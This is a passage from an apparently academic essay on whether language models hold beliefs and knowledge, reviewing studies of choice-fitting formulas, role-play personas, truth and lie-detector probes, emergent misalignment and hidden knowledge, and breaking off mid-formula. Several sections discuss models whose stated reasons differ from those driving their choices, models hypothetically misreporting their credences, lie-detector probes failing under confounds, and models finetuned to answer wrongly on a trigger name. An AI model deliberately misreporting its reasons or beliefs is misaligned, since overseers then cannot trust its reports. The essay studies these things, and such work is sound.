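Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.2 for adherence, with β₀ = 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability and one level worse on safety. The sum is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the model should choose A about 73% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the inferred reason. If the model chooses A and names durability, its stated reason differs from the inferred one.

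Across the three themes and eight model settings, these formulas predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute a model named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were similar (42% of cases) than when one was clearly larger (11%).

An inferred reason could be an artifact of the formula, so Freedman and Toni changed the options in 314 cases where the inferred and stated reasons differed. Removing the attribute that the formula identified changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. The formula was therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on, although the stated reasons weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never gave that as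 their reason.

Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, though they claim only a weak, local form of that view. The weights are also ambiguous. A large weight on efficacy might reflect a belief that efficacy helps patients most over five years, or a preference for efficacy in itself.

The mismatches are only weak evidence against a model having beliefs about the drugs. A model can act on one belief and have a mistaken belief about why it acted, and an interpreter can attribute both. Smolin and Wilder also asked their models how likely it was that a patient was sick, while Freedman and Toni asked theirs which consideration had decided a choice. A model could be good at the first task and poor at the second, so its accuracy in reporting probabilities isn't a reason to trust its explanations of its decisions.

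### Prediction without belief

Freedman and Toni's formula predicts four out of five choices, though it does not include credence. This makes an old objection to interpretationism more pressing, namely that a system might behave predictably, and even sensibly, without believing anything.

An ordinary risk calculator might estimate a patient's chance of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history. A programmer could make it print the probability, compare it with a threshold, and accept or decline bets. Within that domain, it would do extremely well on Smolin and Wilder's test because one number would determine all its outputs, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill.

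An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, as Dennett accepted for chess computers. They can also deny it by applying Dennett's other requirement, that attributing beliefs must explain more than a description of the mechanism does. Anyone with the calculator's formula can predict its outputs without treating it as an agent. No comparable formula is known for a large language model, so attributing beliefs to it explains more about its behavior.

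That reply makes belief depend partly on what we know. If researchers someday understood a model well enough to predict its behavior from its parameters, it would be odd to conclude that the model had stopped believing anything. A better reply is that the calculator handles only one question, while the strong models' answers were consistent across medicine, a game of deception and social science, and across payoffs that weren't used to fit the formula. It is hard to explain this consistency without a state that represents how likely something is and combines with instructions about what to do.

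Still, the hidden number might not represent probability in every model that scores well. It could measure how alarming a patient's profile sounds. An alarming profile would raise both the reported probability and the chance of recommending a test, so the two would predict each other. Varying the payoffs helps separate these explanations. If the number is a probability, it should tip the decision at 10% when a win earns 9 points and at 33.3% when it earns 2. There is no particular reason to expect those thresholds from a measure of alarm. Only the strongest models came close to them, so the case for calling the number a credence is much better for those models.

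### When two interpretations fit

A single model's behavior may also fit more than one set of beliefs. Choices depend on beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter can often change one and make up for it by changing the other.

Suppose a model always reports half its real credence. When it thinks the probability is 24%, it reports 12%, but it still recommends a test because 24% is above the 20% threshold in its instructions. This model would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. Its real credence can be calculated exactly from its report, so its decision adds no information, and higher reports still go with more testing. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it true, and that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

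The same model might instead report its credences honestly but always use half the threshold in its instructions, so that it tests anyone above 10%. Under this interpretation, the model ignores its instructions rather than misstating its beliefs, but both interpretations predict every report and decision equally well. Smolin and Wilder's method would favor this one, but only because the method takes the reports as the scale for z.

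This problem is smaller for the strongest models than the example suggests, because their fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones. An interpreter can take both their reports and their choices at face value. The data give no reason to suppose instead that a model halves its reports and also doubles its thresholds. A principle of charity supports the simpler reading, but that reading is still the interpreter's assumption, which the choices don't prove.

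Inferring a model's beliefs from its choices is harder when nobody knows its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* contrasts language models with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) are familiar enough that we can infer their beliefs from their behavior. When a model only talks, there is also little difference between its actions and its statements, so if it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement should count as its belief. Software agents provide more behavioral evidence. For example, an agent might report that its program works but keep searching for the bug, which would be a reason to discount the report.

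Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people ask and answer questions for reasons, and asks whether the same could be true of a model. If a chatbot tells a user that Paris is in France, it may believe this and want to inform the user. Or it may want to give the reply a helpful assistant would give, and believe only that this is the reply. Both interpretations predict the same answer whenever a helpful assistant would give the true one.

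A model might also have desires that no interpretation can make rational. *Incoherent Values?* looks for preference cycles, in which a model prefers an improved version of A to A, prefers A to B, and prefers B to the improved A. No assignment of values makes all three preferences rational. The paper concludes that models are not yet fully coherent agents. Because interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, cycles also weaken the case for attributing beliefs, at least in the decisions where they appear.

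### Interpretationist and representationalist verdicts

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, first circulated in 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare what interpretationism and representationalism would require of language models. They argue that models satisfy key conditions in several theories of representation, including informational, causal and structural ones. But internal representations aren't enough for beliefs and desires, which they say nearly every theory explains in terms of some combination of representations and dispositions to act. They therefore also ask whether models have robust dispositions to act, and find the evidence inconclusive.

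Smolin and Wilder's results help most with the interpretationist's part of that question. If the beliefs attributed to a strong model predict its choices in new framings and new domains, the model has something like the robust dispositions that interpretationism requires, at least in short decision problems. Smolin and Wilder haven't yet tested tasks with a series of decisions, where an agent has to keep a belief for hours, act on it and revise it.

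For a representationalist, the same results are evidence of a belief but not proof. An internal representation has to produce the choices, and several mechanisms could make 16 answers agree. The model might estimate a probability once and use it for every decision, or it might work out each answer separately from the patient's age, blood pressure and history. An interpretationist would attribute the same credence either way, but a representationalist would want to know which mechanism produced the answers.

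Researchers could look for the difference by fitting a probe to z instead of to facts about who is sick, so that the probe's labels come from the model's own behavior, including its mistakes. They could then change the activations along the probe's direction. If the reported probability, the bets and the recommendation to test all moved by matching amounts, a representationalist would have good reason to agree with the interpretationist about that belief. If only the reported probability moved, the two would still disagree, because the choices would fit a single credence that no one had found in the model.

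## When a model plays a character, whose beliefs are measured?

If someone asks a chatbot whether the Sun orbits the Earth, it will say no. If they first tell it to play Aristotle, it will say yes. Every standard for belief needs a believer, and in this case there are at least four candidates:

- *The network*: the trained parameters that can produce either answer.
- *The conversation*: the network as it runs on one particular exchange.
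- *The default assistant*: the helpful character a chatbot plays when nobody asks for another.
- *The character*: here, Aristotle.

The choice of believer affects tests of honesty. The answer "yes" might count as a lie if the believer is the default assistant, because it contradicts what the assistant believes, but it is a sincere mistake if the believer is Aristotle.

Networks can produce both answers because their training text comes from people who disagree. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats each writer as an agent with desires, intentions to communicate, and beliefs about the world. To predict these writers' text well, a network has to write as if different things were true, depending on whose text it is predicting.

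### The network or the conversation?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the arguments about where a mind in a language model would be, if there is one. They report that Chalmers rejects the network as the mind's location because it is an abstract function and doesn't change during a conversation. Its behavior also varies too much between contexts for any coherent set of beliefs to describe it. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Simon Goldstein similarly worries that much talk about role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs to assign to a whole model, when the beliefs belong to separate agents, roughly one per conversation.

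A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread, which is a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which shoppers can fill and empty even though many computers around the world implement it.

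The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that too little carries over from one step to the next for anyone to be present throughout. He imagines a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every visit, and detailed notes don't make the doctors one person. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model passes on more than a transcript. As it processes each token, it stores vectors that its attention mechanism can use later, and some of these carry something like a belief or an intention. For example, when researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written the first word of the line.

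If the company switches to a different model halfway through that line, the new model receives the words but can't use the stored vectors. It has to compute its own, which may lead to a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then has two minds in succession, at least for a representationalist. Chalmers's thread would continue through the switch. An interpretationist could agree with Chalmers if the same beliefs still made the best sense of the replies.

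### Role-play without an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that either the model or the characters it plays have beliefs in the literal sense. They describe the network and the procedure that generates text from it as a simulator, which has no beliefs or goals of its own and produces characters that only appear to have them. On this view, a chatbot says that the capital of France is Paris because a knowledgeable assistant would say that.

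They compare a character to the hidden object in a game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. They argue that a chatbot likewise never commits to one character. It keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, so there may be no definite answer to whose beliefs it is expressing. They acknowledge that a model with a hidden monologue could write down an object and keep to it. Many current models do reason in writing before they answer.

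When people role-play, by contrast, an interpretationist has good reason not to count the characters as believers. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses a game in which Callum and Roberta each play a character, and Roberta's is a queen. An observer could predict what happens by attributing beliefs to both players and both characters, but attributing them to the players alone is enough, because the queen's beliefs depend on Roberta's. An account of the players also covers what they do outside the game.

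This argument works because Roberta has beliefs of her own. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta and is "role-play all the way down". However, they were mainly discussing networks that had not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. If that training makes the assistant stable enough, the assistant might be the equivalent of Roberta.

### Quasi-belief

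Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief requires only that a system's behavior be interpretable as that of a believer, so researchers can use it without deciding whether any of these candidates really believes anything. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment.

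Congdon objects that telling a model to act as a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs. To him, something so easy to reverse looks more like a prediction about what fits the context than a psychological state.

But an instruction to play a character may change a model's quasi-beliefs less than it seems to. Suppose a model playing Aristotle takes back its claim about the Sun when a user seriously questions it, or uses modern astronomy when a user needs help with a telescope. The best interpretation of the whole conversation is then that an assistant with modern beliefs is playing Aristotle and that its quasi-beliefs about the Sun haven't changed. If the model instead defends the claim and reasons from it, Congdon's objection is stronger.

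### Roles and personas

Beckmann and Butlin think a model takes on some characters more deeply than others. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across conversations. The default assistant is one persona. Another appears in emergent misalignment, where finetuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Roles are shallower, and the assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays Voldemort. A model that researchers have pushed deeper into the character no longer refuses them.

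This distinction gives Beckmann and Butlin two more candidates for the believer. It might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to another persona would contain two believers. Or it might be the machinery that produces a persona wherever it appears, so the default assistant would be a single believer across millions of conversations. That believer could hold contradictory beliefs, since two users might tell it incompatible things about a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

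The proposal that a single believer spans conversations depends on personas having fairly clear boundaries, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary. One of their small experiments suggests that a persona has a basis in the activations. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had begun talking as if it were conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the vectors stored from the model's own replies, moving them toward the default assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model".

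They also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true from false can depend on the persona. If so, a probe used during role-play might detect what the character accepts instead of what the assistant accepts.

### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black tested whether role-play changes a model's beliefs or only what it says. They used 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they collected false statements the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference in the model's results between them can't be explained by one set being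 true and the other false.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways. They gave some models a description of the character, and others up to 32 biographical questions and answers that hinted at who the character was. They finetuned others on 300 answers in character. The most thorough method, open character training, starts from a short text about the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that fit this text over its usual answers, and then trains on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, the researchers also produced emergent misalignment, mainly by finetuning models on bad medical advice.

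They measured belief with a truth probe and with two tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on belief depth. They rescaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. The lift is the change in a false statement's score after training, so a statement that moves from 0.38 to 0.43 has a lift of 0.05. In the challenge test, they put a false claim into the model's previous reply, then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the generalization test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

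| Training | Probe lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After finetuning on in-character answers, the model took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. Prompting also changed what the model said with little effect on its representation of truth. For these shallower methods, it makes sense to describe the model as an assistant playing Darwin.

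Open character training and emergent misalignment led to fairly similar behavior but different probe results. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives a model a different worldview, whereas finetuning on in-character answers directs the model to a character it already contains. They place open character training between the two. Open character training made the Llama model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

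The size of the difference in lift is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.12 is the gap at layer 30 between the lift of falsehoods the characters would have believed and that of falsehoods they would have rejected. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, the gap is 0.20. The claims also differed. The lift of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, and these statements have little in common with outdated physics. The challenge test also begins by giving the model a false claim, so it doesn't show how often the model would make such a claim unprompted. When asked open questions, the misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time.

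Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original and rotated directions was about 0.58, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Open character training rotated the direction further, to an average cosine of 0.40, but produced a smaller lift. Rotation by itself is therefore a poor measure of how far a model's beliefs have changed.

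In a footnote, they define a model's beliefs as what the truth probe and the two behavioral tests reveal together. They call this an operational shorthand "in the spirit of the intentional stance", citing Dennett. But Dennett's stance concerns how well attributing a belief predicts behavior, so a probe's output matters only if it improves those predictions. Judged on behavior alone, the models with open character training believed their characters' claims about as much as the misaligned models believed theirs. A representationalist could use the probe results to argue that the character-trained models believed their claims less. The combined definition doesn't settle which view is right when the probe and the behavioral tests give different results.

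The measures agreed somewhat. Models finetuned on answers in character defended statements with fairly low probe scores about 7% of the time and those with fairly high scores 27% of the time. The correlation was weak (0.21), so a probe score alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will defend a particular claim.

### Representing someone else's belief

A model can represent what a character believes without believing it, as a reader does when following a story. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this difference in Mistral-7B, using stories such as one about a barista named Noor. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version she sees this happen, and in the other she doesn't. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" then gets two labels:

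| Version | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Yes | Yes |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Yes | No |

If all the stories were like the one in which Noor sees the swap, a probe for her beliefs could succeed by detecting what was true. Zhu and colleagues used both versions and trained separate linear probes on each of the model's attention heads. Many heads contained information about what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

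They then tested whether the model used this information. The model originally answered 33% of questions about characters' false beliefs correctly. Steering it toward activations for false statements that the character believed raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering along a direction for the character's belief alone didn't help. The model therefore seems to use a representation of how the character's view differs from the facts of the story.

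Zhu and colleagues treat a model's representation of what is true in a story as the model's own belief. This is generous, because a model can follow a story without believing that the people and things in it exist. Their probes distinguish a character's view from the narrator's, but the model may hold neither.

The character's beliefs are harder to tell from the model's in role-play, because the character is speaking and there may be no narrator to say what is true. Researchers who want to measure the model's own beliefs then need another source for the correct answers.

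### The default assistant as the answer key

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues judge belief by the default assistant's answers. They define a default belief as a stance the assistant expresses consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they establish one by asking the assistant the same question five times. They define lying as contradicting a default belief, even if the model's current character would believe the statement.

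The study used 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models played 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Each model answered every question once as the character and once as the default assistant. The models wrote these answers themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had mainly tested prewritten statements placed in the user's message.

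Eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception mostly did well on the original responses. But every false answer came with instructions to play a character and every true one with instructions to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same instructions to play the character, and several probes did much worse.

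To find out why, they built three tests in which truth went against something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the one the model is more likely to give.
- *Persona belief*: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

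These are the AUCs for Llama for five of the earlier probes, described by their training data, and for a new probe that the researchers designed:

| Training data | Original instructions | Same character instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
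| Stories with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. An AUC of 0.032 means the probe almost always scored the false but obedient answer higher than the true one. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.4 on this test, and it got every comparison wrong on persona belief.

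The new probe's training data included yes-or-no questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so truth was no longer correlated with obedience or likelihood. As von Klinski and colleagues say, its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. The result under the character's instructions is better evidence, because the probe hadn't been trained on these characters. But other confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

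These results also bear on Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, which used a truth probe trained on plain statements outside any chat. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, a similar probe had an AUC of only 0.628 on the original responses and 0.607 under the character's instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues checked that their probe could still separate true from false statements about ordinary facts in a chat, and it had an AUC of 0.92 on Llama. But that check didn't involve a character who disputed the facts, so part of the small lift under role-play might reflect the probe's limits.

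#### A behavioral standard for an internal instrument

The probes take activations as input, but the definition of default belief is behavioral. If a probe disagreed with the assistant's consistent answers, von Klinski and colleagues would count this as the probe's error, whatever the model represented internally. The condition about incentives is supposed to exclude insincere answers, but applying it requires some idea of the model's goals. Because they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, their results can't show whether a probe tracks the assistant's answers or the facts.

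They chose this definition for safety reasons. A user who reads that the Moon landing was staged gets the same misinformation whether the model is deceiving them or playing a conspiracy theorist. The default assistant's beliefs are a sensible reference point for a monitoring system that has to catch false statements, even if the character has beliefs too.

The definition has odd results for fiction. A model playing the Party member counts as lying if it says that British law permits only one political party, even though this is true in the novel and nobody would call an actor a liar for saying it. Fictional characters were consistently the hardest for the new probe, possibly because the model also represents what is true within the story.

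### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Even without a character, two conversations with the same model may not express the same belief. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having models reason about a case before reporting a probability, such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, then restarted the model several times from the end of each piece and asked for the probability. Some reports therefore followed the same reasoning, while others shared only the description of the case.

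They measured how much of the variation in a case's reports came from differences between branches:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

Suppose the branches' averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and reports within a branch also have a standard deviation of 10 points around their average. Both variances are 100, so the share is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder found typical values of about 0.5 for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases in each of their three domains.

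This supports attributing beliefs partly to single conversations, because a model that has reasoned its way to one conclusion differs systematically from a copy that has reasoned its way to another. The figure covers only variation among reports about the same case, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes depends on the conversation. The branches may agree on much else. An observer could usually predict decisions in one branch to some extent from reports in another, but the predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same branch.

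The network's training therefore seems to give its conversations broadly similar beliefs, which then diverge through reasoning. For easy questions, such as whether the Earth is round, the difference hardly matters, and five consistent answers are reasonable evidence of a default belief. For a difficult diagnosis, each of five conversations might reach a definite view that guides its later choices, but their answers might disagree. The assistant would then have no default belief about the patient by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, although an interpretationist could attribute a belief to each conversation.

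## When a probe and an answer disagree, which one shows what the model knows?

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer while a probe reading its activations classifies the right answer as true. Researchers often conclude that the model knows more than its answers show. This is a stronger claim than saying the model believes the right answer, because knowledge also requires truth and, on most accounts, some kind of warrant.

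### What knowledge adds to belief

*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the traditional view that someone knows a claim if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The truth condition rules out mistakes, so nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, no matter how many people expected her to. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses, as when a gambler is certain for no good reason that a coin will land tails, and it does.

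Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Most philosophers also think that truth, belief and justification together aren't enough for knowledge. Suppose someone sees a lifelike robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog in the field. If a real dog is lying out of sight elsewhere in the field, the belief is justified and true, but true only by luck.

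In 1966 Colin Radford argued that knowledge doesn't require belief. In his example, Albert takes a quiz on English history and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, although he thinks he is guessing. He gets most of the other questions right too, so he must have learned the dates at some point. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he doesn't know it because he has no justification. The language models in this section are in roughly the opposite position, since they seem to contain the right answer but don't give it.

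Studies of language models test only part of the traditional analysis of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares this research with five philosophical definitions of knowledge. Most studies count a fact as known if the model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". This tests truth and, loosely, belief, but researchers seldom test for justification or check related facts. If a model correctly names Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's club, that fact would count as known even if the model could not identify Miami as the city where he lives.

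Research on hidden knowledge has similar limits. Its answer key consists of facts, so if a model states the truth while its activations encode a misconception, the misconception can't count as hidden knowledge. The research addresses warrant only indirectly. If a probe finds the right answers to many questions, something in the model is tracking the truth reliably, which might be enough for warrant on a reliabilist view.

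### Three ways to disagree

By 2023 several papers had likened it to lying when a model's answer disagreed with a probe. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues examined these disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old models. In their illustration, the model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer and gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives a 90% probability that "yes" is incorrect.

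They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Only "deception" resembles knowing the answer and saying something else. Liu and colleagues kept the quotation marks because they thought even this pattern was not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

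These are the results for GPT-J. The last column uses a weighted average of the model's probability and the probe's:

| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A well-calibrated source is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. The models often gave high probabilities to answers that were little better than guesses, while the probes' outputs stayed close to 50%. Here the probe may slightly favor the right answer, but it hasn't found a confident true belief behind the model's wrong one.

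Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. On SciQ, combining the probe with the model's answers raised accuracy by almost two points over the probe alone, so the answers must have contained information that the probe missed. That would be surprising if the answers were just a distorted version of what the probe reads.

The comparison also favored the probes because they had learned from labeled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, but slightly less accurate on BoolQ.

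### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the first formal definition of hidden knowledge. They start with a set of plausible answers to a question and a method of scoring them. They then form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

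External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while internal methods can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K under some internal method is clearly higher than under every external one.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how likely the model was to write each answer, how likely it was to judge the answer "True" when asked, and the output of a linear probe:

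| Answer | Correct? | Writes it | Judges it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge.

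But K measures only ranking. All the probe's outputs in this example are below 0.5, so with the usual cut-off the probe would classify both correct answers as wrong. A person who thought "Volvo" was the best of six bad guesses wouldn't know that Volvo makes the bus. Probe outputs aren't credences, so we can't infer whether Gemma was sure from either the low outputs or their perfect ranking.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was fairly accurate when prompted to judge answers. Some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers can therefore be recovered without a probe, by prompting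 the model to judge candidate answers.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it.

The probe's training does not easily explain why it would rank an answer highly when the model never gives that answer. Its correct training examples were the models' first-choice answers, while its incorrect ones came from more random sampling. The probe could therefore have done well in training by detecting which answers the model was likely to give, but it would then have ranked an answer that the model never gives near the bottom.

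The size of the gap is less certain, because the probe learned from about 2,000 labeled questions and the external methods had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training set, so it couldn't have memorized the answers, but it could have learned what a correct answer to this kind of question tends to look like in the activations. A fairer comparison, suggested by Liu and colleagues' finetuned model, would train the model on the same questions before it answers.

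### Hidden or hard to recall?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that knowledge which seems accessible only through a model's activations may appear in its answers in the right context. They tested this on 13 models, including some whose activations outsiders can't read, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Their definitions depend only on behavior. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing part in at least one of two tasks that show it the original passage up to that point. It *knows* the fact if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two differently worded questions in each direction. A question in one direction might be "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and a question in the other might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" For each task or question, the model must be right in more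 than half of the responses that a grader can mark as correct or incorrect.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know. Models also answered reversed questions less accurately than direct ones, but the reversed questions were generally no harder when models could choose from a list of answers.

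The gap between the two figures depends partly on the definitions, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact, while a single failure rules out knowledge. A model that reliably answers three of the four questions about Oasis doesn't know the fact by this standard, though most people would say it knows something about the band's first gig. The effect of reasoning is better evidence, because it is measured on the same model and the same questions, with and without reasoning.

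A much smaller hint can also help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer (perhaps "Can" for "Canberra") and let the model finish. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Starting with a random token made the answers worse.

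The first token also reveals part of the answer, so someone who had never learned the capital of Australia might guess it from "Can". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and had the same probability under the model. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, but could seldom produce those beginnings on their own, because they gave other, wrong beginnings a higher probability.

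This strengthens the case that models contain right answers they don't give. The experiment uses no probe, so the result can't be partly due to the labels a researcher used to train one. It also suggests that the model answers wrongly because it produces a wrong first word before using the information that would have led it to the right one, and not because it is concealing the answer.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

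Nobody had trained the models in those experiments to answer incorrectly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". They did this for eight models and 12 sets of questions. In one set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he classifies a city as northern if it lies east of Greenwich.

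They then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that predicted the model's output would reproduce Bob's errors, while one that tracked the correct answer would differ from the output on those questions. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer.

The researchers compared each probe with a floor, the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

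gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

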